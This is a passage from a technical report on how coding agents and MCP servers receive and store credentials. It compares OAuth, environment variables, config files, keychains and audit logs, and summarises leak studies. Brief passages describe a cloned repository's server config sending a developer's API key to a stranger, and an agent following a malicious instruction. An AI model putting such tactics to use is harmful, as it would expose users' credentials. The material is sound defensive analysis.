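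The single audit trail promised in the extension's announcement covers decisions about access across every connector. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* explains that the extension does not inspect MCP traffic once the client has its token. Okta's log could show that the developer's agent obtained access to the tracker on Tuesday afternoon, but an administrator would need the tracker's own log to learn that the agent then closed forty bug reports.

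Like an ordinary token, the assertion does not identify the agent session. Parecki and colleagues reserve an optional field to identify whoever is acting on the employee's behalf, but leave the rules for filling and checking it to future work.

The flow starts from an employee's login, which limits its use for unattended work. The agent that triages bug reports at 2 a.m. may still be able to use it, because an identity provider can choose to accept a refresh token from the developer's earlier login and issue a new ID-JAG without the developer present. A build pipeline that belongs to no employee has no such login. For pipelines and background services, the Model Context Protocol recommends a separate extension, OAuth Client Credentials, in which the program authenticates as itself.

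This flow doesn't cover local servers. The local server that passes the developer's queries to the database has no authorization server to receive an ID-JAG, so the company can't use Okta to control whether the agent reaches the database. If the company hosts its database at Supabase, it could switch to Supabase's remote server, but someone would still have to change the old password.

A company can also add a control in the client itself. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes central lists that specify which MCP servers are permitted or forbidden. The Copilot app, Copilot's command-line tool and Visual Studio Code enforce these lists. If a list is malformed or the client can't verify it, the client blocks the server. GitHub warns administrators not to treat a server's label as a security control, since users can rename servers. The lists can keep unapproved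 servers out of those three clients, but they don't affect the credentials that approved servers use.

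## How developers supply credentials through environment variables and local files

Under the Model Context Protocol's specification, a local server that queries a database "should not" use the protocol's OAuth flow and should instead take its credentials from the environment. Because the wording is "should not" rather than "must not", the server's developer can depart from the rule for a good reason.

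A remote server receives requests over the network from users it doesn't know, so it needs OAuth to establish whose data each of them may see. A local server doesn't have this problem because the agent starts it, as Anthropic's *MCP quickstart* explains, but it still needs to log in to the database. The Model Context Protocol's tutorial allows it to use a credential from the environment or a library built into the server, which may run its own browser login. A local server can therefore still use OAuth with the service behind it, since the rule covers only the connection between the agent and the server.

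The specification doesn't cover how a password should get into the environment or where the developer should keep it beforehand, though those choices largely determine who can read it.

### The password's route to the database

If a hosting company runs the database, the developer copies the password from the company's dashboard. Colleagues with the right role may be able to view or reset it there, and other programs on the developer's desktop can usually read the clipboard.

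The developer then registers the server with Claude Code (the package name here is invented):

```
claude mcp add --env DB_PASSWORD=s3cret --transport stdio db \
  -- npx -y example-db-server
```

Shells normally save typed commands in a history file, so that file now contains the password too. According to Anthropic's MCP reference, the command by default writes the server's details to `~/.claude.json`, in the developer's home directory, under the path of the current project. The entry looks roughly like this:

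```json
{
  "projects": {
    "/home/dev/invoices": {
      "mcpServers": {
        "db": {
          "type": "stdio",
          "command": "npx",
          "args": ["-y", "example-db-server"],
          "env": { "DB_PASSWORD": "s3cret" }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Any program running under the developer's account can normally read this file, and so can the laptop's administrator. Other users can read it only if the permissions on the file and its parent folders allow it.

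When the developer starts a session, Claude Code reads the file and starts the server with `DB_PASSWORD` in its environment. The password isn't in the language model's context at this point, and would enter it only if the agent opened the file or a command printed the password. Because the entry attaches the variable to one server, the agent's shell commands don't receive it. But those commands run under the developer's user account, so they can open `~/.claude.json` unless a sandbox stops them.

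The server reads the variable and logs in to the database. All the code in the server's package can read the variable too, including libraries that the package's author didn't write. On Linux, other programs running under the same account can usually read the server's environment variables, but other ordinary users can't.

Anthropic's PostgreSQL example exposes the password more widely. It uses DBHub, a server that takes the whole connection string, including the password, as a command-line argument. By default, Linux lets every user on a machine see the arguments of all running processes, so anyone logged in to a shared development machine can read the password while the server runs. The exposure hardly matters on a laptop with one user. Anthropic advises developers to put a read-only database account in the connection string, which limits what a thief or an agent that makes a mistake could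 do with it.

### What child processes inherit

A developer can keep a database password out of the configuration file by exporting it as an environment variable in the terminal before starting the agent. The file then contains the reference `${DB_PASSWORD}` instead, and Claude Code fills in the value. The file can be shared without exposing the password, but more processes receive the password because programs started from that terminal inherit it.

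The operating system normally gives each new process a copy of its parent's environment, so a password set in the terminal passes to the agent and then to the shell commands it runs. If one of those commands runs the test suite, the tests inherit the password, and so does any installation script they trigger. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, warns that any subprocess the agent starts can read these variables. A literal value in one server's `env` field doesn't spread in this way. A reference to an environment variable is better for a file that other people will see, but it exposes the password to more processes.

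Some agents limit what they pass on. OpenAI's Codex starts MCP servers with only a few harmless variables, such as `USER` and `PATH`. The Codex commit *feat: update McpClient::new_stdio_client() to accept an env* gives the reason: developers commonly have sensitive API keys in their environment, and a server should get one only if the user has configured that. In OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*, the setting `env_vars` lists variables to forward by name, and `env` sets values directly. A Codex entry for the database server could therefore look like this:

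```toml
[mcp_servers.db]
command = "npx"
args = ["-y", "example-db-server"]
env_vars = ["DB_PASSWORD"]
```

Codex also has a separate policy, with an automatic filter for secrets, for the shell commands it runs.

Sources disagree about whether Claude Code restricts the environment variables its MCP servers inherit. According to the Codex commit, it does, and Codex's change follows its example. But a personal blog post, *Why your MCP server cannot see env vars from .bashrc*, describes the servers as plain child processes that inherit the parent's environment. A developer can check a given version by adding a test server that lists the names of its variables.

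The post describes a common problem in which developers set variables in `.bashrc`, a file that interactive terminals load, and then find that their MCP server can't see them. An agent started from a terminal that has loaded the file inherits the variables it exports, but an agent started from a desktop icon usually doesn't. The post therefore overstates the problem when it concludes that nothing Claude Code launches will ever see such a variable. It recommends setting the variable in the MCP configuration or in a system configuration folder, which again leaves the password in plain text.

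Limiting which environment variables an agent inherits can also keep secrets from it. Bernstein's *env isolation* describes a program that launches coding agents with only approved variables. The program drops `DATABASE_URL` and similar variables before the agent starts, so the agent's subprocesses can't inherit them either. The filter doesn't cover files, so the agent could still read a password in `~/.claude.json`.

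### Why a .env file is not a vault

Many projects keep passwords in a `.env` file, a plain text file in the project folder with lines such as `DB_PASSWORD=s3cret`. When the application starts, a library reads the file and copies the values into the process's environment.

An environment variable delivers a value to a process and disappears when the process ends, so the developer still has to store the value somewhere between runs. A `.env` file is a better place for it than source code but offers little protection, which helps explain why advice on using one differs. The MCP tutorial warns against putting client credentials in code, recommends environment variables or specialised secret storage, and has the reader put a client secret in a `.env` file for its sample project. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* counts `.env` files among the poor practices that the company's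 researchers found in earlier work and again in MCP configuration.

A vault encrypts its contents, checks who is requesting them and can record each request, but a `.env` file does none of this. Anyone who can read the file can use the credentials in it, and there is normally no record of who read it. Git can also include the file in a commit unless a developer has excluded it.

Coding agents open project files as part of their work, so they may read credentials stored there. Claude Code can block this if the developer configures it to. Anthropic's sample settings include rules denying the agent's file-reading tool access to `.env` files and a `secrets` folder. Programs that the agent runs don't use that tool, so if the agent runs tests that load `.env`, any password in it still enters the test process, and a badly written error message could print it where the agent will read it.

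### Where the value waits between sessions

The developer can keep the database password in several places, or put a reference in the shared file and keep the value elsewhere.

| Place | Who can read the value there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Literal value in a project file, such as `.mcp.json` | Everyone with a copy of the repository | It stays in the repository's history after someone deletes it |
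| Reference in a project file, such as `${DB_PASSWORD}` | Nobody, from the file alone | Each developer must still keep the value somewhere |
| User-level file, such as `~/.claude.json` | The developer's programs and the machine's administrator | Plain text, with automatic backups |
| Operating system's keychain | Programs that the system allows, once the user has unlocked it | Many configuration formats can't use it for a local server's variables |
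| Hosted platform's variable store | The jobs that receive it, and sometimes administrators | The job usually gets an ordinary environment variable |

**Project files.** Anthropic intends teams to commit `.mcp.json` so that everyone gets the same servers. If the developer had added `--scope project` to the earlier command, Claude Code would have written the password into that shared file. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) points out that deleting the password in a later commit doesn't remove it from Git's log.

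A reference to an environment variable avoids this, and Claude Code accepts one in a server's command, arguments, environment, address or headers. But references create a different risk when someone else wrote the file. A cloned repository could define a remote server and put `${ANTHROPIC_API_KEY}` in its headers, so that the agent sends the developer's key to a stranger. Claude Code prevents this for a set of well-known credential names, which it treats as empty in a remote server's address and headers. Other names, such as `API_KEY`, still expand, so a developer should look for them before approving a repository's servers. Claude Code is stricter with scripts that a repository supplies to generate headers, and runs them without any variable whose name contains a word such as `TOKEN`, `PASSWORD` or `KEY`.

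The user-level file, `~/.claude.json`, stays out of the repository, but it contains more than server entries. According to Anthropic's settings page in July 2026, it contained the user's OAuth session. By October, Anthropic described its contents as account details, server configurations, trust decisions and some preferences. According to Anthropic's authentication page, the login tokens are in the Keychain or in a separate file, `.credentials.json`. It isn't clear whether the session moved or only the description changed. Either way, any literal password in a server entry is still in `~/.claude.json`.

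Before each write to the file, Claude Code also saves a timestamped copy in `~/.claude/backups/`, where it keeps the five most recent copies. If the developer removes the database password with a Claude Code command, the copy saved just before that change still contains the password until newer copies replace it. A developer removing a password has to check the live file, this folder and any backup service that copies the home directory.

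Claude Code stores its login and the client secrets for OAuth servers in the macOS Keychain, but the `env` values of a local server stay in the configuration file. When the Keychain is locked, as it may be in a remote SSH session, Claude Code stores its login in `.credentials.json` instead.

Codex gives users more choice over where credentials are stored. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* shows that Codex keeps its own login in a file by default but can use the system keyring instead. Users can separately choose whether MCP OAuth tokens are stored in a file, in the keyring or in a location selected automatically. SecretSpec, which criticised Claude Code for storing tokens in plaintext on Linux, credits Codex with offering this option.

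A keychain protects well against someone who copies the disk, but less well against a malicious program running under the user's account. Netwrix says that Visual Studio Code extensions run without a sandbox and can decrypt each other's stored secrets, because programs running as the user can get the encryption key from the keychain.

Visual Studio Code can also ask the developer for a token, so that nobody has to write it in the shared file. Not every editor supports this. In *Secure secret handing for MCPs*, a thread on the Cursor editor's forum, Piotr_Olchawa wanted to use the feature because a security team had asked for a way to keep secrets out of `mcp.json`. The reply was that Cursor silently ignores the part of the file that requests the token.

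Teams that run agents in an automated build system usually keep credentials in the system's secret store. For example, a guide from Scripps AI Enablement tells users to copy Claude Code's one-year token there. A job can then use the token without a person present, but the programs the job starts may inherit it.

### How common static keys are

The best-known estimate of what credentials open-source MCP servers use comes from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a report by Astrix, which sells security products for non-human identities. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the researchers combined many narrow searches, by programming language or by typical lines of code, and sorted the results by stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. They found 5,205 repositories and downloaded each one's README, the page that explains how to install and use the software.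 They then used a language model to assess from each README whether the repository was a real MCP server, what type of credential it used and how the user supplied it.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Servers that require credentials | 88% |
| Servers that use API keys or personal access tokens | 53% |
| Servers that use OAuth | 8.5% |
| Servers that mention credentials of a type the model couldn't identify | 26.4% |
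| API keys that servers take from environment variables | 79% |

The last figure applies only to API keys, not to all servers. The sample is also smaller than the headline number. Skverer reports that about 30% of the downloaded repositories were not real servers, and that the servers collected make up about 19% of an estimated 20,000. Both figures imply that the percentages are based on between 3,600 and 3,800 servers.

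The unidentified group is large, but it probably doesn't overturn the main result. The three credential types add up to the 88% of servers that require credentials, so even if every unidentified server used OAuth, OAuth's share would be about 35%, well below 53%. This assumes that the language model classified the other servers correctly. Skverer doubts some of its classifications, including whether a server needs a credential at all.

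READMEs show what authors tell users to do, but not how many people installed a server, whether a user's variable came from a plain file or from a vault at launch, or whether a key had narrow permissions. The study also omits companies' private servers and remote services with no public code, and the latter are the most likely to use OAuth. Its results don't separate local servers from remote ones. The protocol's specification calls for local servers to get credentials from the environment, so some of the 79% reflects authors who followed it. The study is good evidence that static keys were normal in public MCP code in 2025, but it doesn't measure how companies' agents get their credentials.

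Netwrix cites another count, by Trend Micro, in which 48% of 19,402 server implementations recommended storing credentials in plaintext. This doesn't confirm Skverer's similar figure of 53%, which measures the type of credential servers use rather than how they advise users to store it. Both counts date from 2025, before enterprise-managed authorization became stable and before the July 2026 specification.

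### File permissions since 2025

In April 2025, Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* examined what happens to a key on real machines after someone installs a server. On macOS, the configuration file of Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, had permissions that let every user on the computer read it, including any API keys inside. The code editors Cursor and Windsurf stored conversation logs with the same permissions. A community-made server for the design tool Figma saved the user's token in a file that other users could also change, depending on the system's settings. An attacker could then replace the token with one for the attacker's own account, and the victim would save confidential designs there.

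The loose permissions on the Claude Desktop file may have mattered less than they seemed to. Another user can't open a file without access to the folders above it, and macOS normally blocks other accounts from a person's Library folder, where Claude Desktop keeps this file. Programs running under the victim's own account could still read it.

About a year later, in May 2026, Netwrix examined 14 AI tools and found uneven progress. Claude Desktop's file on macOS still often had the same permissions. Claude Code made its credentials file on Linux accessible only to the owner, except under the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which lets Windows users run Linux tools. Files on the Windows side appear there with permissions open to everyone, so any process in the Linux environment could read the tokens. Netwrix also lists Cursor's world-readable logs as a known issue, though it may be repeating the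 2025 finding.

The first sample servers for MCP used GitHub's older, broader type of personal access token and, for PostgreSQL, a plain username and password. Skverer says the official examples were corrected after thousands of developers had already copied the pattern.

### Why developers use static keys

Many developers have no OAuth option. Trail of Bits would like every web service to support OAuth, but accepts that some don't and that tools for those services have to ask for a key. Conventional databases usually expect a username and password.

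Developers also use static keys because some jobs run unattended. Claude Code can't run the browser login in its non-interactive mode, so a person has to sign in beforehand. If a remote server demands a new login during the job, the job continues without that server's tools. An agent that triages bug reports overnight could therefore finish its run without having opened the tracker. A static key avoids this problem while it stays valid. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI MCP OAuth*, calls OAuth impractical in unattended environments and recommends a setting that reads a bearer token from an environment variable.

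Static keys can also be easier to set up than OAuth. When a server supports neither automatic registration method, the developer has to register an application in the service's portal, note a client ID and secret, choose a port for the redirect and give all of this to Claude Code. Pasting a token takes one step. OAuth is easier when it works properly, and Trail of Bits argues that signing in through a browser is usually much simpler than editing a configuration file.

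A static key can grant narrower access than OAuth. In Anthropic's GitHub example, the developer limits a token to chosen repositories, whereas an OAuth server with one scope for all its tools doesn't offer that choice.

How a company buys its AI model can also affect how its developers supply credentials. Claude Code loads the connectors that an organisation manages in claude.ai only when the developer has signed in with a claude.ai subscription. Developers who use an API key or reach Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, have to add each server themselves, using a browser login if the connected service offers one and a pasted key if it doesn't.

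## Who approves, limits and traces access once developers hold the credentials

A developer who pastes a database password into a configuration file makes several decisions that an administrator could otherwise make, or at least see. The table below compares the arrangements in the running example. The two OAuth columns describe the issue tracker, and the last column covers any credential the developer copies, such as a personal access token for the tracker or the database password.

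| | Individual OAuth consent | Enterprise-managed authorization | Developer-held credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who approves access** | The developer, unless the service requires an administrator's approval | The company's administrators, though the service can still refuse | The developer, or whoever gave the developer the password |
| **Who chooses its scope** | The agent requests scopes and the developer accepts them | Administrators set a limit, which the service may narrow | Whoever creates the token or the database account |
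| **Who knows it exists** | The developer and the service | The identity provider, the service and the administrators | The developer and perhaps the service, but often nobody knows about every copy |
| **Whose name appears in the service's log** | The developer's, sometimes with the client's | The developer's, sometimes with the client's | The developer's for a personal token, or a shared account's |
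| **Who owns it when the developer leaves** | Nobody, since it depends on the departed developer's account | Nobody, since the identity provider stops approving new tokens | Nobody for a personal token; for a shared password, whoever runs the database |

### Approval and scope

A single developer makes the decision both when consenting individually and when pasting a token, but the two methods differ in how much the service lets the company veto. GitHub illustrates this because it issues many kinds of credential. According to GitHub, an organisation's owner can deny an OAuth app access to the organisation, which cuts the app off there for every employee who approved it.

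GitHub has two types of personal access token. GitHub's *Enforcing policies for personal access tokens in your enterprise* explains that, by default, organisations must approve each newer, "fine-grained" token before it can reach their private resources. The older "classic" tokens work without approval unless the organisation has banned them. Developers can therefore get access sooner with a classic token, which usually has broader rights. A company that requires approval for fine-grained tokens without banning classic ones may push its developers towards the riskier type.

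OAuth doesn't guarantee narrow access either, since the developer can accept only the scopes that the service defines. An OAuth app that needs to read issues on GitHub has to request the `repo` scope, which also covers the code. GitHub explains that a GitHub App, the newer type of integration, can request access to issues alone, and whoever installs it chooses the repositories. Database access depends on the account the password belongs to. If the team shares one account that can change every table, the developer can't narrow that access by editing a file on the laptop.

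### Who knows the credential exists

An owner of a GitHub organisation can list and revoke the fine-grained tokens that have access to it, but has no direct view of classic tokens.

Moving to OAuth only partly fixes this, because the company can then block an app but still has no list of the individual tokens. When an employee approves an OAuth app while signed in through the company's single sign-on, GitHub automatically authorizes the app's token for the organisation. Neither the employee nor an administrator can see that authorization in GitHub's interface.

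A database administrator knows which accounts exist but not how many files contain their passwords. A successful login looks the same whether the password came from a vault or from a forgotten backup of `~/.claude.json`.

### Whose name appears in the log

When an agent uses a developer's personal access token, the service records its actions under the developer's name. An administrator who finds that a bug report was changed at 2 a.m. can't tell from the name alone whether the developer or the agent changed it. GitHub's audit log helps with this. *Identifying audit log events performed by an access token* explains that entries for events outside the web interface include the type of authentication, the token's scopes if it has any, and a hash of the token. An administrator can search for the hash to find everything else that token did. Creating a separate token for the agent
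 helps further, because if the agent shares one with the developer's personal script, an administrator can't tell from the log which of them acted.

A shared database password makes access harder to trace. If ten developers and their agents all log in as `invoice_app`, the database records `invoice_app` each time. Network addresses and login times may narrow the search, but they don't prove who was responsible.

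Delegated OAuth can identify both the user and the client. GitHub's log has fields for the person and the OAuth application on some events, as GitHub's event reference shows. But South reports that services often log an agent's call exactly as they would log the user's own. The white paper distinguishes impersonation, in which the agent is indistinguishable from the user, from delegation, in which the token also identifies the agent. A delegated token can do this with a field called `act`, short for actor:

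```json
{
  "sub": "developer@company.example",
  "client_id": "https://agent.example/oauth/client.json",
  "scope": "issues:write",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-17" }
}
```

The token's `sub` field identifies the developer, and its `act` field identifies the agent. If the tracker logs only `sub`, the administrator can't identify the agent from the log, even though the token contained that information.

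Services also don't use `act` consistently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes common rules for it. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) would add an identifier for each agent instance and details of its platform, model and runtime environment. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force has adopted a related draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). All three are still drafts, so a company choosing a service should ask to see a real log entry for an agent's call.

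### When the developer leaves

Somebody has to know what each non-human identity is for and whether the company still needs it. A personal access token has an obvious owner, but GitHub's tokens become inactive when their creator loses access to the resource, according to *Managing your personal access tokens*. This helps shut out a former employee, but it also breaks anything the team built on that person's token. If the overnight triage agent used the developer's token, it would stop working after the developer left.

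A team can share a credential so that its automation doesn't depend on one employee's account, but the credential may then outlast everyone who remembers why it exists. GitHub offers two ways to avoid that dependence. A machine user is an ordinary account set aside for software, and the company has to manage its password and pay for its seat. A GitHub App acts under its own bot name and keeps working after the person who installed it leaves. Its access tokens last an hour, but somebody must manage the private key that the app uses to request them.

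South recommends that companies manage agents much as they manage staff accounts, with formal steps for creating an agent, transferring its ownership and removing it. One proposal would extend SCIM, a protocol that companies use to create and delete staff accounts across many services, to give each agent its own record with owners and group memberships. Deleting the record would then remove the agent from every connected service. This would work well for registered agents but would not address a copied database password that nobody had recorded. Someone would still have to change that password after a developer who knew it left.

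Atlassian notes that under enterprise-managed authorization, access can also follow changes in group membership. If the tracker belongs to the billing group and a developer moves to another team, an administrator can remove the developer from that group without having to find a token on the laptop.

### Okta's test of a shared agent identity

An agent may also receive more access than the person it works for. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) tested this with three users and a finance MCP server that had separate scopes for reading one's own pay, reading everyone's pay and changing anyone's pay. Charlie, an engineer, was entitled to read only his own pay. Alice, who planned compensation, was entitled to read everyone's pay but not change it. Bob, who ran finance, was entitled to all three scopes.

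Each user had an assistant agent make three requests. The first asked to see the user's own pay, the second also asked to see everyone's pay, and the third added the right to change it. Okta ran the nine requests under two set-ups. In one, the agent was a service application, an identity meant for ordinary software, and exchanged the user's token for one the finance server would accept. In the other, the agent had its own identity in Okta's directory and used Cross App Access, the pattern behind enterprise-managed authorization.

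Agents obtained tokens for the six requests that stayed within the user's rights, whether they used the service application or their own identities. The service application also obtained tokens for the three requests that exceeded those rights, which let Charlie's agent read and change everyone's pay and let Alice's agent change it. The authorization server refused all three when the agents used their own identities.

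The service application failed because the authorization server checked only the application's permissions, not the user's. An application that works for Bob needs all three scopes, so Charlie's agent could get them too. A shared database account has a similar weakness, because it needs enough rights for everyone who uses it and the database can't reduce them for each person.

Okta sells the set-up that did better, and it ran the test on its own server. It published decoded tokens and error messages, which show what the agent could have presented to the finance server, but no record of the agent reading or changing a salary. The tokens that granted too much access still contained Charlie's or Alice's email address, so a finance server that checked the user's rights before answering could have refused the requests. Another company's authorization server might also check the user during the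 token exchange, since the standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), supports delegation as well as impersonation.

The published tokens also show that Okta, the identity provider, didn't stop the excessive requests in the better set-up. It issued Charlie's agent a signed assertion that listed the scope for reading everyone's pay. The finance server's authorization server then refused the request when the agent presented the assertion. A company that adopts this arrangement therefore needs a correct policy at the service, or at least a test that its identity provider removes excessive scopes.

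Okta's test is good evidence against giving a shared identity to an agent that serves people with different rights. It is weaker evidence about developers who hold their own credentials, because Okta didn't test a personal access token, and a token with Charlie's rights normally wouldn't let an agent read Alice's salary. On this risk, a pasted personal token may be safer than a centrally managed service application.

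### What a company can enforce on developers' machines

A company can control the agent on a laptop even when it doesn't control the agent's credentials. In Claude Code, an administrator can deploy managed settings, which override the developer's user and project files with a few exceptions. Anthropic describes several ways to deliver them, including from its servers, through the operating system's device management and as a file in a system folder. A sample policy from Anthropic centrally imposes the block on reading `.env` files and makes Claude Code ignore the developer's permission rules.

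By default, a developer can connect Claude Code to any MCP server. An administrator can deploy a file called `managed-mcp.json` to restrict the agent to a fixed set of servers, or use a less strict list of allowed servers. To allow the database server from the running example, the list could look like this:

```json
{
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverCommand": ["npx", "-y", "example-db-server"] }
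  ]
}
```

Without the first setting, Claude Code combines the company's list with the developer's own, so a developer can add servers. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks a local server's command and arguments against the list, but not its `env` block, so the list doesn't control which account the server uses. A developer could replace a test password with the production one, and the server would still match.

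An administrator can also have Claude Code export records of the MCP servers and tools that developers use. These records could show that someone has connected the agent to a database, but not which password the agent used.

These controls depend on the agent enforcing them. Anthropic calls the settings it delivers from its servers "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a laptop that the company doesn't manage, a developer can bypass them without administrator rights. A session can also miss the policy by accident:

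- If the developer sets an environment variable to reach Claude through another provider, such as Amazon's Bedrock, Claude Code doesn't fetch the settings.
- A build job that uses an API key from Anthropic's developer console doesn't receive the policy that the company set in claude.ai, because the key belongs to a separate organisation.
- If the first attempt to fetch the settings fails, Claude Code normally starts without them. An administrator can make it refuse to start instead.

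Anthropic recommends installing settings through device management for stronger enforcement, because the operating system can then stop developers from editing them. But cloud sessions that Anthropic hosts don't read a laptop's settings, so a company that uses both laptops and cloud sessions needs to deliver its policy to each separately.

Even a policy that reaches the agent may not block every route to the database. Anthropic warns that a rule against the `curl` command, which sends web requests, doesn't match the same program when the agent calls it as `/usr/bin/curl`. A list of MCP servers doesn't stop the agent from running a database program directly in the shell. A sandbox that restricts network access is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how the agent writes the command.

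Each coding agent also has its own policy system. GitHub requires an MCP server to pass every layer of policy in Copilot, while Claude Code by default takes most settings from the highest-ranked managed source and ignores the rest. Cline has a separate list of allowed servers. An administrator whose developers use all three has to maintain three policies and still can't control any other agent a developer installs.

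Limits set at the service apply whichever agent or laptop the developer uses. Besides banning classic tokens, a GitHub enterprise can set a maximum lifetime for personal access tokens. By default, fine-grained tokens must expire within 366 days, and classic tokens don't have to expire. If the company shortens the limit, GitHub blocks its members' longer-lived tokens from the organisation but doesn't revoke them. SSH keys that someone created with a classic token also keep working after the ban. On the database, the account's permissions limit access even if the developer removes every control from the laptop.

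### The case for developer control

Developers have a reasonable case for managing some credentials themselves, partly because it can be faster. Someone investigating a bug can paste a password in a minute, while an administrator may need days to approve a new service and configure the identity provider. But central control can be faster for a service the company has already set up. Anthropic's managed connectors, for example, are ready when an employee first signs in. Developer control is therefore faster mainly for new services and those that don't support central approval.

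A company can recover some of that speed without giving up review. Cline's documentation advises most organisations to allow selected MCP servers rather than block all local ones, so developers keep useful tools. It also tells administrators to read a server's source code and check its permissions before approving it, which takes time but is needed only once for each server or major update.

Narrow test accounts are a better reason for developer control. A developer can create a database account that reads only invented invoices and give the agent that password. If the password leaks, or the agent follows a malicious instruction, nobody gets customer data. Centrally approving the agent's access to the production database would protect customers less, because the agent could still misuse the data it was allowed to read.

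However, nothing makes the developer stay with the test account. The wrong invoice totals might appear only in real customer records, and the developer could switch to production by changing one value, a change the list of allowed servers wouldn't catch. The company gets the full benefit only if it keeps production passwords away from developers or gives them read-only accounts with sensitive columns removed. Developers can then manage their test credentials freely without being able to expose much.

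Credentials that work without the identity provider are useful when that provider fails or doesn't support the service. If Okta is unavailable, a developer with a database password can still investigate a fault in the invoicing system. But the password also still works when an administrator uses Okta to block the developer. To prepare for outages without leaving a permanent password on every laptop, a company can set up a few emergency accounts, store their passwords centrally and check afterwards how they were used.

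## How secrets leak from agent configuration, skills and transcripts

A database password can leak without anyone breaking into the developer's laptop. Someone may publish a file that contains it, or a program may print it and the agent's software may record the output. In the running example, the password could leak from the MCP configuration, a file the coding agent writes, an add-on the developer installs, or a session transcript.

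### Secrets in published MCP configuration

GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting secrets, found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) separately reports 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files. A check confirmed that 2,117 of these (8.8%) still worked.

The number of working secrets is probably higher than 2,117. Many passwords, private keys and custom tokens cannot be checked automatically, and GitGuardian says this is true of 46% of the critical secrets it finds across all sources. A password for a database inside a company's network could also fail a check from outside and still work for an employee. But some of the other 21,891 secrets must no longer work, so the total of 24,008 overstates how many a thief could use.

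The most common valid secrets were Google API keys (19.2%), connection strings for PostgreSQL databases (14%), and keys for Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search (11% to 12% each), which agents use to search or collect web pages. GitGuardian gives these as shares of the valid secrets in its chart, but describes the 14% as a share of all the secrets in these files in the text beside it. The first reading implies about 300 connection strings and the second about 3,400. The smaller number is safer to quote. Connection strings are the most worrying type on the list because each normally contains the database's address, a username and a password.

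GitGuardian puts much of the blame on setup guides that tell users to paste keys into configuration files, command-line arguments or connection strings, as Anthropic's PostgreSQL example does.

GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Every employee, contractor and agent with access to an internal repository's code can read the secrets in it, even though the public can't.

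### Why the 3.2% leak rate doesn't prove that Claude Code causes leaks

GitGuardian also reported a leak rate of 3.2% for commits that list Claude Code as a co-author, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, turned this comparison into a causal claim. Its AI-generated summary states that coding tools "doubled the rate" of leaks compared with human developers.

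The rates seem to measure secrets per hundred commits, not the share of commits that contain a secret. Dividing 28.65 million secrets by the 1.94 billion public commits of 2025 gives 1.48%, almost exactly the baseline. On this measure, a commit that publishes a file with twenty keys would count twenty times.

Commit size could explain part of the gap. A coding agent can write a whole application in one commit, while the baseline includes one-line corrections to documentation. An agent connecting a new project to five services handles more keys that could leak than a person fixing a spelling mistake.

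Developers who use Claude Code may also differ from those who don't. GitGuardian reports that 54% of active developers on public GitHub made their first commit in 2025. If newcomers are more likely both to use Claude Code and to commit keys by accident, commits made with the tool would contain more secrets even if it had no effect on leaks. The comparison also misses developers who use Claude Code but remove the co-author line.

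A better test would compare the same developers' commits with and without the tool, on similar projects and with changes of similar size. GitGuardian doesn't claim to have done this, and it warns against reading the gap as "a simple tool failure", because developers decide what to accept and publish. Secrets per commit fell slightly in 2025, as secrets grew by 34% and commits by 43%, but that average combines commits made with and without the tool, so it doesn't show the tool's effect.

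None of this rules out Claude Code as a cause of leaks. The tool could well make them more likely, and one of its features automatically writes secrets to files.

### Commands that "don't ask again" saves

Before Claude Code runs a new shell command, it normally asks the developer for approval. Suppose the coding agent tries to check the incorrect invoice totals by querying the database directly. It takes the database password from the project's configuration and includes it in the command. The developer reads the request and selects "Yes, and don't ask again".

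Claude Code has to save that decision somewhere. Anthropic's documentation explains that the first standing approval of this kind creates a file called `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. The rule in that file is the command itself, so the result looks roughly like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=s3cret psql -h db.example.com -c 'SELECT total FROM invoices')"
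    ]
  }
}
```

An agent's settings file can easily collect many secrets, even if the developer hasn't pasted a password anywhere and may not know that the file exists. *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (Christian, 2026) describes opening a Claude Code settings file to repair an MCP entry and finding 37 credentials among the approved commands.

Security researchers at UpGuard overlooked the problem when they collected 18,470 Claude configuration files from public GitHub repositories to study which permissions developers grant. They described such files as containing no credentials, but at the rate a later study found, about 200 of the files would have contained at least one.

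A developer can avoid saving the password by referring to an environment variable in the command, since the saved rule then contains only the variable's name. The developer can also approve a pattern. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the example `Bash(npm run:*)`, which covers a family of commands without recording any particular one. But a pattern broad enough to cover every database query would also cover a query that deletes the invoices.

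### Lakera's scan of npm packages

The settings file does little harm while it stays on the laptop, but it can become public when the developer publishes the project as a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. npm builds the package from the project folder, and Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* explains that npm doesn't exclude `.claude/` by default or warn if it is present. Listing the files to publish is safer, because npm then includes the folder only if the list covers it.

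Lakera, an AI security company, built a program that monitored npm's change feed, downloaded each new or updated package and searched it for the settings file.

| Result of the scan | Number |
|---|---|
| Packages that Lakera monitored | About 46,500 |
| Packages with a `.claude/settings.local.json` file | 428 |
| Settings files with credentials | 33, in 30 packages |

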